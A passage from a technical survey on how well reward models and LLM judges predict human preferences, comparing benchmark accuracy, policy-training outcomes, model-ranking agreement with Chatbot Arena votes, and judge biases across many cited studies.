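When a choice depends on detailed instructions, a prompted language model is probably a better judge than a dedicated reward model, and it would add little reassurance if a second dedicated reward model agreed with the first.

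### What disagreement reveals

UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen ordered 40.3% of pairs differently. If one response in every pair is truly better, exactly one of the two models is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate, or about 20%.

Ties weaken this conclusion but may not remove it. If half the pairs were ties, and the two models agreed on them only by chance, ties would account for 25 of the 40.3 percentage points of disagreement. The other 15.3 points would come from pairs in which one response really was better. The models would disagree on 31% of those pairs, and their average error rate there would be at least 15%. Chance disagreement on ties could explain the full 40.3 points only if 81% of the pairs were ties. That is conceivable for ten responses from one model, and only human comparisons of those responses could show whether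 it is true.

The argument also holds only if both reward models predict the preferences of the same people. Two reward models trained on different groups' choices can disagree about politics or taste even when each predicts its own group correctly. In *IF-RewardBench*, language models were worse at judging requirements about style and social situation than requirements about numbers or format, and Wen, Niu and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit the first kind.

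Agreement between reward models doesn't guarantee that they are right. Gaebler and colleagues warn that closer agreement with existing reward models need not mean better alignment, because models trained on human preferences can all reward flattery. In the test by Christian and colleagues, two reward models disagreed on about 22% of pairs. One of them must be wrong on each of those pairs, so their average error rate had to be at least about 11%. Measured against the human ranking, it was about 35%, because they were also both wrong on many pairs where they agreed.

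## Experiments that change only the reward model

Two reward models can rank responses differently and still train equally good policies. To measure a reward model's effect on the policy, researchers train policies with different reward models, keeping the starting model, prompts and training method the same, and compare the results. These experiments are expensive, so most use fewer than 20 reward models, and only one of those below had people judge the trained policies.

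### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different released reward model. They picked popular, recent ones that did well on the original RewardBench.

The untrained policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each reward model scored all 16 responses, and the one it scored highest became the preferred response in a training pair. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn position in the reward model's ranking, and this position was the same for all nine reward models. DPO then trained one copy of the policy on each set of pairs. For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained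 policies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models.

The last column of the table shows how often the reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one from the same language model, averaged over five subjects.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62% |
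| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61% |
| None (the untouched policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61% |

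Arena scores come from the Bradley-Terry formula, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The best policy leads the worst by 44 points, so users would prefer it about 56% of the time. A developer who picked one of the nine reward models at random would have had an average regret of 26 points, which corresponds to users preferring the best policy over the chosen one 54% of the time.

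These differences are modest in any one conversation, but four reward models clearly improved the policy and four gave no gain. ArmoRM's policy scored 11 points above the untouched one, but their intervals overlap. The best reward model raised the policy by 38 points, about three-quarters of the 50-point gap between the untouched policy and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. Larger reward models did not reliably help more. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron came last, and the smaller InternLM2 model beat the larger one by 31 points.

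It is unclear from the votes which of the top four is best, since even the intervals for the first and fourth overlap. But voting noise can't explain the whole spread, because the nine scores have a standard deviation of 17 points and each has a standard error of about 5. The intervals don't include random variation between training runs, because only one policy was trained with each reward model.

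Frick and several of his co-authors had also built the Athene models, which ranked first and second. The voters didn't know which policy they were judging, so this can't have influenced their votes.

### What predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues then compared the Arena scores with many measurements of the reward models. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. A reward model's average accuracy on these votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores, and its accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt had a slightly higher one, up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any subject in which its reward model is weak. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models was almost unrelated to the Arena scores, and scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with them.

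With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers found this one by trying many metrics. A single reward model can also change the correlation a lot. In the table, accuracy on correctness correlates with the Arena scores at 0.60, but at only 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. The negative result for RewardBench is also weak evidence, because the researchers had chosen reward models that scored high on it, which left a narrow range of scores.

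The good result for accuracy on human votes may depend on whose votes they were. Chatbot Arena supplied most of the training prompts, the earlier votes and the final judges, so the test measured agreement with the population that later judged the policies. A developer with different users would need a sample of those users' preferences to repeat the result.

### Choosing among 16 responses

Comparing reward models takes much less computation with best-of-N sampling, because the same responses can be used for all of them. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven tests covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction-following and chat. Each of 113 reward models chose one response per prompt, and the researchers scored the chosen responses.

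The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their choices. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor of that quality. Its mathematics section was especially useful for predicting quality on mathematics and coding.

The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, and the researchers had trained many of them themselves with different data and settings. Correlations are usually higher when quality varies this much, so the correlation is probably lower than 0.87 for a developer choosing among the top five.

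### Overall correlation can hide weak ordering within a prompt

Each question in RewardBench 2 compares responses to the same prompt, as best-of-N requires. Many evaluations of LLM judges instead report one correlation between the judge's scores and reference scores across all prompts and responses. Landesberg shows that this correlation can be high even for a judge that chooses poorly.

The overall correlation has two parts. Let b_J be the share of the variance in the judge's scores that lies between prompts, and b_R the same share for the reference scores. Then

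r_overall = √(b_J × b_R) × r_between + √((1 − b_J)(1 − b_R)) × r_within.

Here r_between is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting those averages. Only r_within reflects the ability to choose between responses to one prompt.

For Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, b_J is 0.74 and b_R is 0.81, so the formula becomes

0.47 = 0.77 × 0.53 + 0.22 × 0.27.

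The first term contributes 0.41 and the second only 0.06. A judge that recognised which prompts tend to get good answers, but ordered the answers to each prompt at random, would have an overall correlation of 0.41. Perfect ordering within prompts would raise it only to 0.63. The actual judge picked the best of four responses 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In a smaller comparison, all five judges had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. GPT-5.2 had 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.47 and 0.27. Landesberg also rescaled the judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but had almost no effect on the quality of the chosen responses, because the rescaling kept the scores in the same order.

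From these data, Landesberg estimates that when choosing among four responses, a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to get half of an oracle's gain and about 0.76 to get three-quarters. These thresholds apply to one judge's scoring format, which produced many ties. A judge that gives finer scores would need a lower correlation.

### Training with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised this average to about 60, as long as they suited the training setup. Reward models that scored below that range did worse, so the benchmark could identify poor ones, but differences of up to 19 points within the range had little effect. DPO on the preference data that the researchers used for their reward models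 gave an average of 60.3.

Reward models that did not match the training setup gave much worse results. One group started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Another learned only from the Skywork preference data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. The different starting model had the larger effect, and some of the highest scorers on RewardBench 2 failed to improve the policy. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

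The effect of lineage is surprising because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained base and differ only in their later training. Most released reward models are less closely related to a given developer's policy than these two models are to each other. The researchers advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from their own model, rather than use the released copy.

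Other experiments do not show such a strong lineage effect. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same Llama 3.1 family as the policy, gave no gain, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, gave 26 points. That experiment used DPO on the policy's original responses, which may be less sensitive to a lineage mismatch than PPO. A mismatch is therefore a reason to run a short test before a full training run, but not to rule out a reward model.

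### Four policies, and a different order

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four policies with PPO, using five released reward models and their own, POLAR. The table gives each policy's average score on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
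| InternLM2 7B | 57.8 | 48.1 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 58.1 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 65.3 |
| Skywork 8B | 57.9 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 66.1 |
| Skywork 27B | 58.3 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 66.6 |
| WorldPM 72B | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| POLAR 7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

Swapping one released reward model for another changed the average by at most 1.9 to 3.9 points, depending on the policy. The same two released models were best for all four policies, so a developer who had found them using one policy could have used them for the others. The InternLM2 reward models had no advantage with the InternLM3 policy, which is further evidence against a general lineage effect.

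This order conflicts with the human votes. Both experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four InternLM2 and Skywork reward models. Of the four, only InternLM2 7B clearly improved the policy in the votes, but it finished behind both Skywork models on the benchmarks.

Scores on individual subjects explain part of the conflict. On general tasks, the Llama policy rose from 15.6 to 25.4 and 26.5 with the two InternLM2 models, slightly more than with the two Skywork models. But its coding score fell from 70.7 to about 59 with the InternLM2 models and only to about 67 with the Skywork models. If Chatbot Arena users mostly judged ordinary conversation, they would have noticed the improvement more than the loss. This can't explain why the policy trained with InternLM2 20B did poorly in the votes, since it had the highest general-task score of the four. The change from DPO to PPO may also have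 mattered.

POLAR improved the policies much more than the released reward models did, but it isn't a direct replacement for them. It is pretrained to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model, then trained on human rankings. During PPO it scores each response against a reference answer, so the developer has to supply a good answer to every training prompt.

Dou and colleagues separated these effects by removing parts of the design. The InternLM3 policy scored 59.7 when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that had neither POLAR's pretraining nor reference answers. Adding the references raised the score to 60.8, and adding the pretraining raised it to 63.2. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers gave only 56.4, so the gain did not come from the answers alone.

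Some of these differences did not show up in tests of preference accuracy. The 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of POLAR had similar accuracy, but the smaller one raised the Llama policy's score to 52.7 and the larger one raised it to 56.3. That gap is wider than the range among the five released reward models on the same policy.

### One benchmark that predicted training results and one that did not

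Accuracy is more useful when the benchmark resembles the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the culturally appropriate response from four. CARB covers ten cultures and includes questions on customs, values, safety and idioms. The paper compares it with M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into many languages.

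They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and tested the resulting models on three sets of cultural questions. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results (a correlation above 0.77). Their scores on M-RewardBench, a translated general benchmark, explained less than 10% (a correlation below 0.32). Best-of-16 sampling with 20 reward models showed the same difference between the benchmarks. The translated benchmark was therefore a poor way to predict which reward model would improve cultural knowledge.

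GPT-4o may have inflated CARB's correlation somewhat, because it wrote and translated many of CARB's questions and also graded the policies' answers on two of the three final tests. But CARB also predicted the results of the third test, which has fixed correct answers.

The researchers also edited responses to see what affected the reward models' scores. The scores of the best models on CARB changed most when an edit altered the cultural fact at issue. Weaker models' scores changed more with rephrasing, a change of language, or the removal of an explicit mention of the culture. This could explain why CARB predicted the outcome of training, since a policy can easily learn to mention a culture by name without learning anything about it.

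These results also complicate the finding about lineage. Accuracy on CARB predicted the results of reinforcement learning even though the 17 reward models came from different base models and the policy was the one Malik and colleagues had trained.

### Similar accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two generative reward models.

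| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Effect on the policy | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so the training curves did not reveal the problem. To find a cause, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each reward model's reasoning with a reference explanation of the correct choice. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might correctly choose the more sympathetic of two replies, but only because that reply has bullet points. During training, it would then reward bullet points instead of sympathy.

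Lai and colleagues then measured how well a reward model's accuracy correlated with the average benchmark score of the policy trained with it, using these two reward models and five others. The correlations were only 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on the Chatbot Arena votes. For a stricter measure, which requires both the right choice and the right reason, the correlations were 0.92 to 0.96.

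The low correlations for accuracy are mostly due to the collapse with RRM-32B. Among the other six reward models, accuracy correlates with the outcome at 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 on the same three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the stricter measure also does somewhat better among those six, at 0.90. Accuracy was thus a reasonable guide to most of these reward models but didn't indicate which one would ruin the policy. The experiment can't show how often such a collapse would happen, because it used few reward models and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 varied only from about 73% to 76%.

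Accuracy was even less informative in a test of personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used six released reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a small Qwen policy. An LLM judge then scored the responses against each user's stated wishes. The reward models' accuracy on two existing benchmarks barely predicted how they ranked on the judge's scores, with Spearman correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark had correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. About a quarter of random orderings of six items would give a correlation of 0.37 or more, so even this is weak evidence of a relationship. The paper reports narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but testing more prompts cannot make up for having only six reward models.

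### Choosing training data

The result may depend less on the reward model when developers use it only to decide which existing preference pairs to keep for training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, report that their results changed little when they varied the size and family of their proxies and the amount of data used to train them.

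Each pair in their data had a label for a single aspect of quality. They trained a small reward model on the labels for each aspect, then scored each pair with the models for the other aspects. If those models also scored the labelled winner higher, the pair was likely to be useful. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the 30% of pairs with the strongest agreement. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

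| Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0% |
| All | 21.1% |
| Random 30% | 19.6% |
| 30% chosen with small reward models | 26.1% |
| 30% chosen with the dataset's own ratings | 25.4% |

The method should tolerate a fair amount of random error because it combines several reward models, limits the influence of extreme scores, and needs only a rough division between pairs to keep and pairs to drop. The label for which response in a pair is better also comes from the dataset, not from the reward models.

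But the proxies were too alike to test the broader claim that the choice of reward model doesn't matter. All had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them on the same preference data with the same correction for length. Because they differed in size and family, they would make some different errors, but all would share any bias from that data. The 3-billion-parameter proxy also did slightly better than the 1-billion one.

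Two other comparisons in the paper changed more than the reward model. Replacing the reward models with the dataset's own ratings lowered the corrected win rate by only 0.7 percentage points, which supports the claim of low sensitivity. But removing the proxies' length correction weakened the results. The method thus seems robust to random errors in the reward models but not to a bias they all share. A released reward model trained on other data could have such a bias, and the experiment did not include such a model.

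### Why best-of-N results follow accuracy more closely than PPO results

Wen and colleagues' simulations showed the same contrast, probably because PPO moves the policy further from the tested responses and depends on the gaps between scores. With N = 16, the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 1.8, so best-of-N still chooses responses that the policy often produces.

The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues has features of both. Its training pairs depended only on how each reward model ranked the original policy's responses, so the size of the gaps between scores could not matter. But DPO then changed the policy, and this could carry a reward model's mistakes over to new prompts.

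Some of the contrast in Malik and colleagues' results may come from their methods. They tested 113 reward models of very different quality with best-of-N, but only 17 with PPO. For PPO, they also reported the best checkpoint from runs with various settings. If a weak reward model improved the policy for a while and then damaged it, the reported score would come from before the damage. A developer who trained for a fixed number of steps might see larger differences between reward models.

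### Why benchmark averages can stay flat when votes differ

Preference training can greatly change an answer's tone, length and organisation without changing whether it is correct. Voters respond to these changes, but many benchmarks do not measure them.

An average can hide such changes, as it did for the six policies that Lai and colleagues trained without a collapse. After training, their average scores on eight tests ranged from 57.6 to 61.7, a spread of about 4 points, depending on the reward model. The spread was 13 points on WildBench and 14 on Arena-Hard, two tests that use an LLM judge to grade open-ended answers. One policy gained 27 points on Arena-Hard and lost 9 on a mathematics competition, but its average rose by less than 4 points.

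The different starting policies may also explain why most reward models helped in one experiment and only about half did in the other. Tulu 3 8B SFT had no earlier preference training, so almost any competent reward model could improve it. Frick and colleagues started from a model that Meta had already trained on preferences, which left less room for improvement and made a mediocre reward model more likely to have no benefit.

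None of these experiments measured both human votes and a broad benchmark average for the same trained policies. The contrast between flat benchmarks and differing votes therefore also reflects differences in algorithm, starting model and checkpoint selection.

### What one policy and one recipe leave untested

Frick and colleagues note that their ranking applies to one base model and one training method. They used DPO on a fixed set of responses, and they expect PPO could cause more overoptimisation or require different qualities in a reward model. If the nine reward models needed different learning rates or KL penalties, using the same settings for all of them would favour some over others. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of the ranking was due to chance.

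Dou and colleagues' experiment with four policies is some evidence that results carry over from one policy to another, at least for benchmark averages under PPO. But Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed between policies. The largest policy in any of the experiments above had 32 billion parameters, so developers of larger models have little direct evidence.

A developer who can train two policies with different reward models can choose between them using votes from its own users. About 500 votes would usually be enough to detect a 44-point lead, the largest difference between any two of the policies Frick and colleagues trained. Detecting a 10-point lead would take about 9,500 votes, but choosing the wrong policy would then matter much less, because users would prefer the better one only 51% of the time.

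## Rankings of finished models compared with human votes

Collecting votes on every pair of candidates is expensive, so developers often rank finished models with a proxy instead. This should be easier than guiding training, because most of the candidates were not trained with the proxy and much of its random error averages out. The rankings are also easy to check against Chatbot Arena, where users have cast more than a million votes between pairs of models.

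### From scores to a ranking

Suppose an evaluator, either a reward model or an LLM judge, has scored every candidate's response to every prompt. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, compare four ways to turn these scores into a ranking:

- **Mean:** average each model's scores.
- **Median:** take each model's middle score.
- **Win rate:** for each prompt, find the share of rival models whose responses scored lower, then average over prompts.
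- **Bradley-Terry:** treat each pair of scores on a prompt as a contest, and fit one strength per model so that the formula best predicts the winners.

Win rates and Bradley-Terry scores rank models in nearly the same order when every model meets every other equally often. The two rankings can differ on human votes because users compare some pairs more often than others. A model that won 60% of its comparisons against strong models may be better than one that won 70% against weak models, and the Bradley-Terry fit accounts for this difference in opponent strength.

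Researchers usually use Kendall's tau to compare an evaluator's ranking of models with a human ranking. Tau gives every pair of models the same weight, so swapping the two worst models lowers it as much as swapping the two best. A high tau therefore doesn't guarantee that the evaluator picks the best model, and its pick may be good even when tau is low.

For the eight reward models in *JuStRank*, the choice between the four methods changed tau by less than 0.04. The choice can matter much more for LLM judges. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B scored 18 models on the AlpacaEval prompts. The Spearman correlation between its ranking and the human one was 0.56 when models were ranked by mean score and 0.88 when they were ranked by Bradley-Terry strength. The judge gave most responses similar scores,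 and Bradley-Terry, which counts wins, preserved the small differences between responses to the same prompt. But neither method is always better. With Mixtral 8x7B as the judge on the Arena-Hard prompts, the correlation was 0.67 by mean score and 0.27 by Bradley-Terry strength.

### How well reward models rank 59 models

Gera and colleagues tested 48 evaluators on responses to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Eight were released reward models. The other 40 came from prompting ten language models in four ways: to give a score from 0 to 100, to choose a grade from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", to answer yes or no to whether the response was good, or to compare it with a response from an early GPT-4. For the yes-or-no question, the score was the probability of "yes". The human ranking came from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on difficult English prompts, and 59 models appeared in both the responses and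 the votes.

The table shows all eight reward models and some of the LLM judges, ranked by Bradley-Terry strength.

| Evaluator | Tau with human ranking | Decisiveness | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 1.8 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, grade | 0.82 | 4.8 | 0.079 |
| GPT-4o, comparison | 0.81 | 3.1 | 0.085 |
| Mistral Large, grade | 0.81 | 5.5 | 0.086 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.100 |
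| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.77 | 1.4 | 0.076 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.76 | 1.8 | 0.092 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.72 | 1.9 | 0.098 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.71 | 2.4 | 0.113 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.71 | 2.3 | 0.114 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.63 | 2.5 | 0.138 |
| Mistral Large, yes or no | 0.37 | 1.2 | 0.123 |

The best reward model has only 8 billion parameters, but it ranked the models about as well as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B. It ordered 91% of pairs the same way the voters did, and the worst reward model ordered 81% that way. The choice of grading prompt could matter more than the choice of reward model. Mistral Large's tau was 0.81 when it gave a grade and 0.37 when it answered yes or no. Scalar reward models avoid this problem because they don't use a grading prompt.

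The evaluators and the voters did not judge the same responses, because the vote data record only which model won. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference, so even a perfect evaluator might not reach a tau of 1.

### Decisiveness and bias towards particular models

Many evaluators produce more lopsided win rates than people do. To measure this decisiveness, Gera and colleagues fit a curve that converts human win rates into the evaluator's. The curve is the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. At α = 1 the win rates match. At α = 2 a human win rate of 80% becomes 90%, and at α = 5 it becomes 98%.

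Decisiveness does not change the order of the models, and it lets a developer find that order with fewer prompts, but it exaggerates how much the developer would lose by choosing the weaker model. A developer who sees a 90% win rate may pay for a more expensive model that users would prefer only 80% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the voters, since disagreement among people pulls human win rates towards 50%.

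An evaluator's bias towards particular models can change their ranking. After correcting for decisiveness, the researchers subtract the human win rate from the evaluator's for each candidate and average the difference over opponents. The last column of the table is the standard deviation of this average across candidates. A value of 0.085 means that the evaluator's win rate for a model is typically about 8.5 percentage points too high or too low.

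Across all 48 evaluators, tau correlated at −0.56 with bias and 0.55 with decisiveness. Among the eight reward models, the correlations were −0.88 and −0.53. Less biased evaluators therefore tended to rank models better in both groups, but more decisive evaluators tended to rank better only in the full set.

Evaluators share some biases, so switching from one to another would often not reveal them. Most evaluators overrated Athene-70B, often by enough to rank it first. They also underrated an early version of GPT-4, which voters ranked 27th and the evaluators ranked 38th at the median. Judges' bias towards their own models was less consistent. Llama 3 70B overrated itself by about 15 percentage points when it gave grades or scores, but not when it answered yes or no.

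### Close candidates and different prompts

A bias of a few percentage points matters most when the candidates are close. Gao and colleagues recalculated tau using only pairs of models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings, leaving out pairs that the voters could not separate. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 when the models in each pair were no more than about 40 rating points apart. At a 40-point gap, users prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

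Frick and colleagues trained nine policies with different reward models, and all nine scored within 44 points of each other. An evaluator that has ranked well-known models very accurately could therefore still easily misorder a team's own training runs.

The correlation with human votes also depends on the prompts. When Qwen2.5 72B ranked the 18 models, the Spearman correlation was 0.84 on Arena-Hard prompts but only 0.49 on AlpacaEval prompts. A developer who changes the prompts therefore needs to check a judge's published correlation again.

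### Why a good ranker can be a poor trainer

Frick and colleagues also used reward models to rank the 20 strong models in their set of earlier Chatbot Arena votes. The reward models scored the same responses that people had voted on, unlike in *JuStRank*. The table compares these rankings with how much each reward model improved its policy in the DPO experiment.

| Reward model | Agreement with individual votes | Tau for 20 models | Gain of trained policy (Arena points) |
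|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.57 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.56 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.68 | −6 |
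| Always choose the longer response | 59.8% | 0.29 | – |

The correlation between tau and the gain from training is 0.06. With only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest tau on the 20 models, but training with it did not improve the policy. Training with OffsetBias, which had the lowest tau, improved the policy by 22 points.

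Agreement with individual votes doesn't alone determine how well a method ranks models, because the ranking also depends on how the method's errors are distributed across models. Always choosing the longer response agrees with more individual votes than three of the reward models do, but its errors consistently favour models that write long responses, so its ranking is poor. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agrees with the fewest votes, but its errors must mostly cancel between models.

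Suppose people prefer model A to model B 65% of the time, and a reward model matches each person's choice 57% of the time, whichever model the person chose. The reward model will then prefer A 52% of the time. This is the correct order, but a developer would need about 1,500 prompts to have a 95% chance of ranking A first, compared with 27 human votes. In training, the same errors label the worse response as preferred in many pairs, which weakens the signal the policy learns from.

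The candidates also differ. Models from different developers have recognisable habits of style and layout, and a reward model can rank them well using habits that happen to correlate with quality. Those habits are much less useful for choosing between 16 responses from one policy. Frick and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that agreement on individual pairs is a finer measure than agreement on a ranking of models.

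A reward model can also rank one set of finished models well and another less well. OffsetBias had a tau of 0.77 on the 59 models in *JuStRank* but only 0.52 on these 20. ArmoRM's tau was about the same on both sets. The 20 models were probably harder to tell apart because all were strong, but ArmoRM's result suggests that this doesn't affect every reward model equally.

### Five LLM judges and nine models

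In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested what happens when a developer changes only the judge. They used LLM judges, not trained reward models, so their results apply only indirectly to reward models. They preregistered the study, fixing their predictions and analysis before collecting the main results.

Five judges from three companies compared the responses in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine models. Each contest had one user's vote. The judges saw each pair of responses in both orders, and a judge's verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order. The researchers predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but rank the models much as the voters did, with a median tau above 0.8.

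| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Correct conclusions | Extra credit for its own company's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | +0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | +0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | +0.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | −0.04 |

Kappa, which measures agreement with individual votes (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was low for every judge, as the researchers had predicted. But the median tau, which measures agreement with the human ranking, was only 0.67, below the threshold. The two best judges each reversed 2 of the 36 pairs in that ranking, Opus and Sonnet reversed 6 each, and Luna reversed 15. Leaving out Luna raises the median to 0.78, which is also below the threshold.

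Human votes produced a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of models. The fourth column shows how often each judge picked the same winner, counting only pairs where the judge's result was also significant. Developers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company, and Han and Kim tested whether this helps. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong on the same one, so using both gave the same results as using one. When either was paired with Luna, 7 of the 8 shared conclusions were correct, but the two judges shared no conclusion on the other 15 pairs.

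Requiring two judges to agree raised the average precision across the three low-cost judges from 0.80 to 0.90. All of the gain came from discarding Luna's errors. Comparing two judges can reveal that one is unreliable, but their agreement doesn't establish that a conclusion is correct, because it looks the same to the developer whether both judges are good or one is poor.

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to match the human winner reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas eight pairs required at least 50 human votes. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, the weaker judges failed to match the human winner reliably on some pairs: 8 for Opus, 6 for Sonnet and 16 for Luna. The likely cause is bias, which also limits how many human labels a judge can save.

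The last column shows some of that bias. It gives the amount by which a judge overrates its own company's models, relative to the human votes, minus the average amount by which it overrates other companies' models. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' models, but Haiku favoured other companies' models. Luna's largest error was to overrate Anthropic's models by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule against using a judge from the same company as a candidate would not have prevented that error.

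The larger Anthropic judges agreed less with Chatbot Arena's voters than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that stronger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they did not test this. A low tau here shows only that a judge's preferences differ from the voters' preferences.

Tau is also a coarse measure with only nine models. Random errors could have produced every judge's result, although the preferences for particular companies were clearly systematic. The finding about replication depends heavily on Luna, which ran with reasoning turned off, and Luna may do better under other settings. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they say were logistical reasons.

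### Why another study found stable rankings

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) concluded that model rankings on *LLMEval-Fair*, a test built on Chinese university exam questions, were robust to the choice of judge. GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored the same 1,300 answers from 13 models. The Spearman correlations between the three judges' rankings were 0.85 to 0.90.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of statistic. Kendall's tau for the same rankings was 0.69 to 0.78, which would also have missed Han and Kim's threshold. The studies also compared different things, since the *LLMEval-Fair* figures describe agreement between judges rather than with people.

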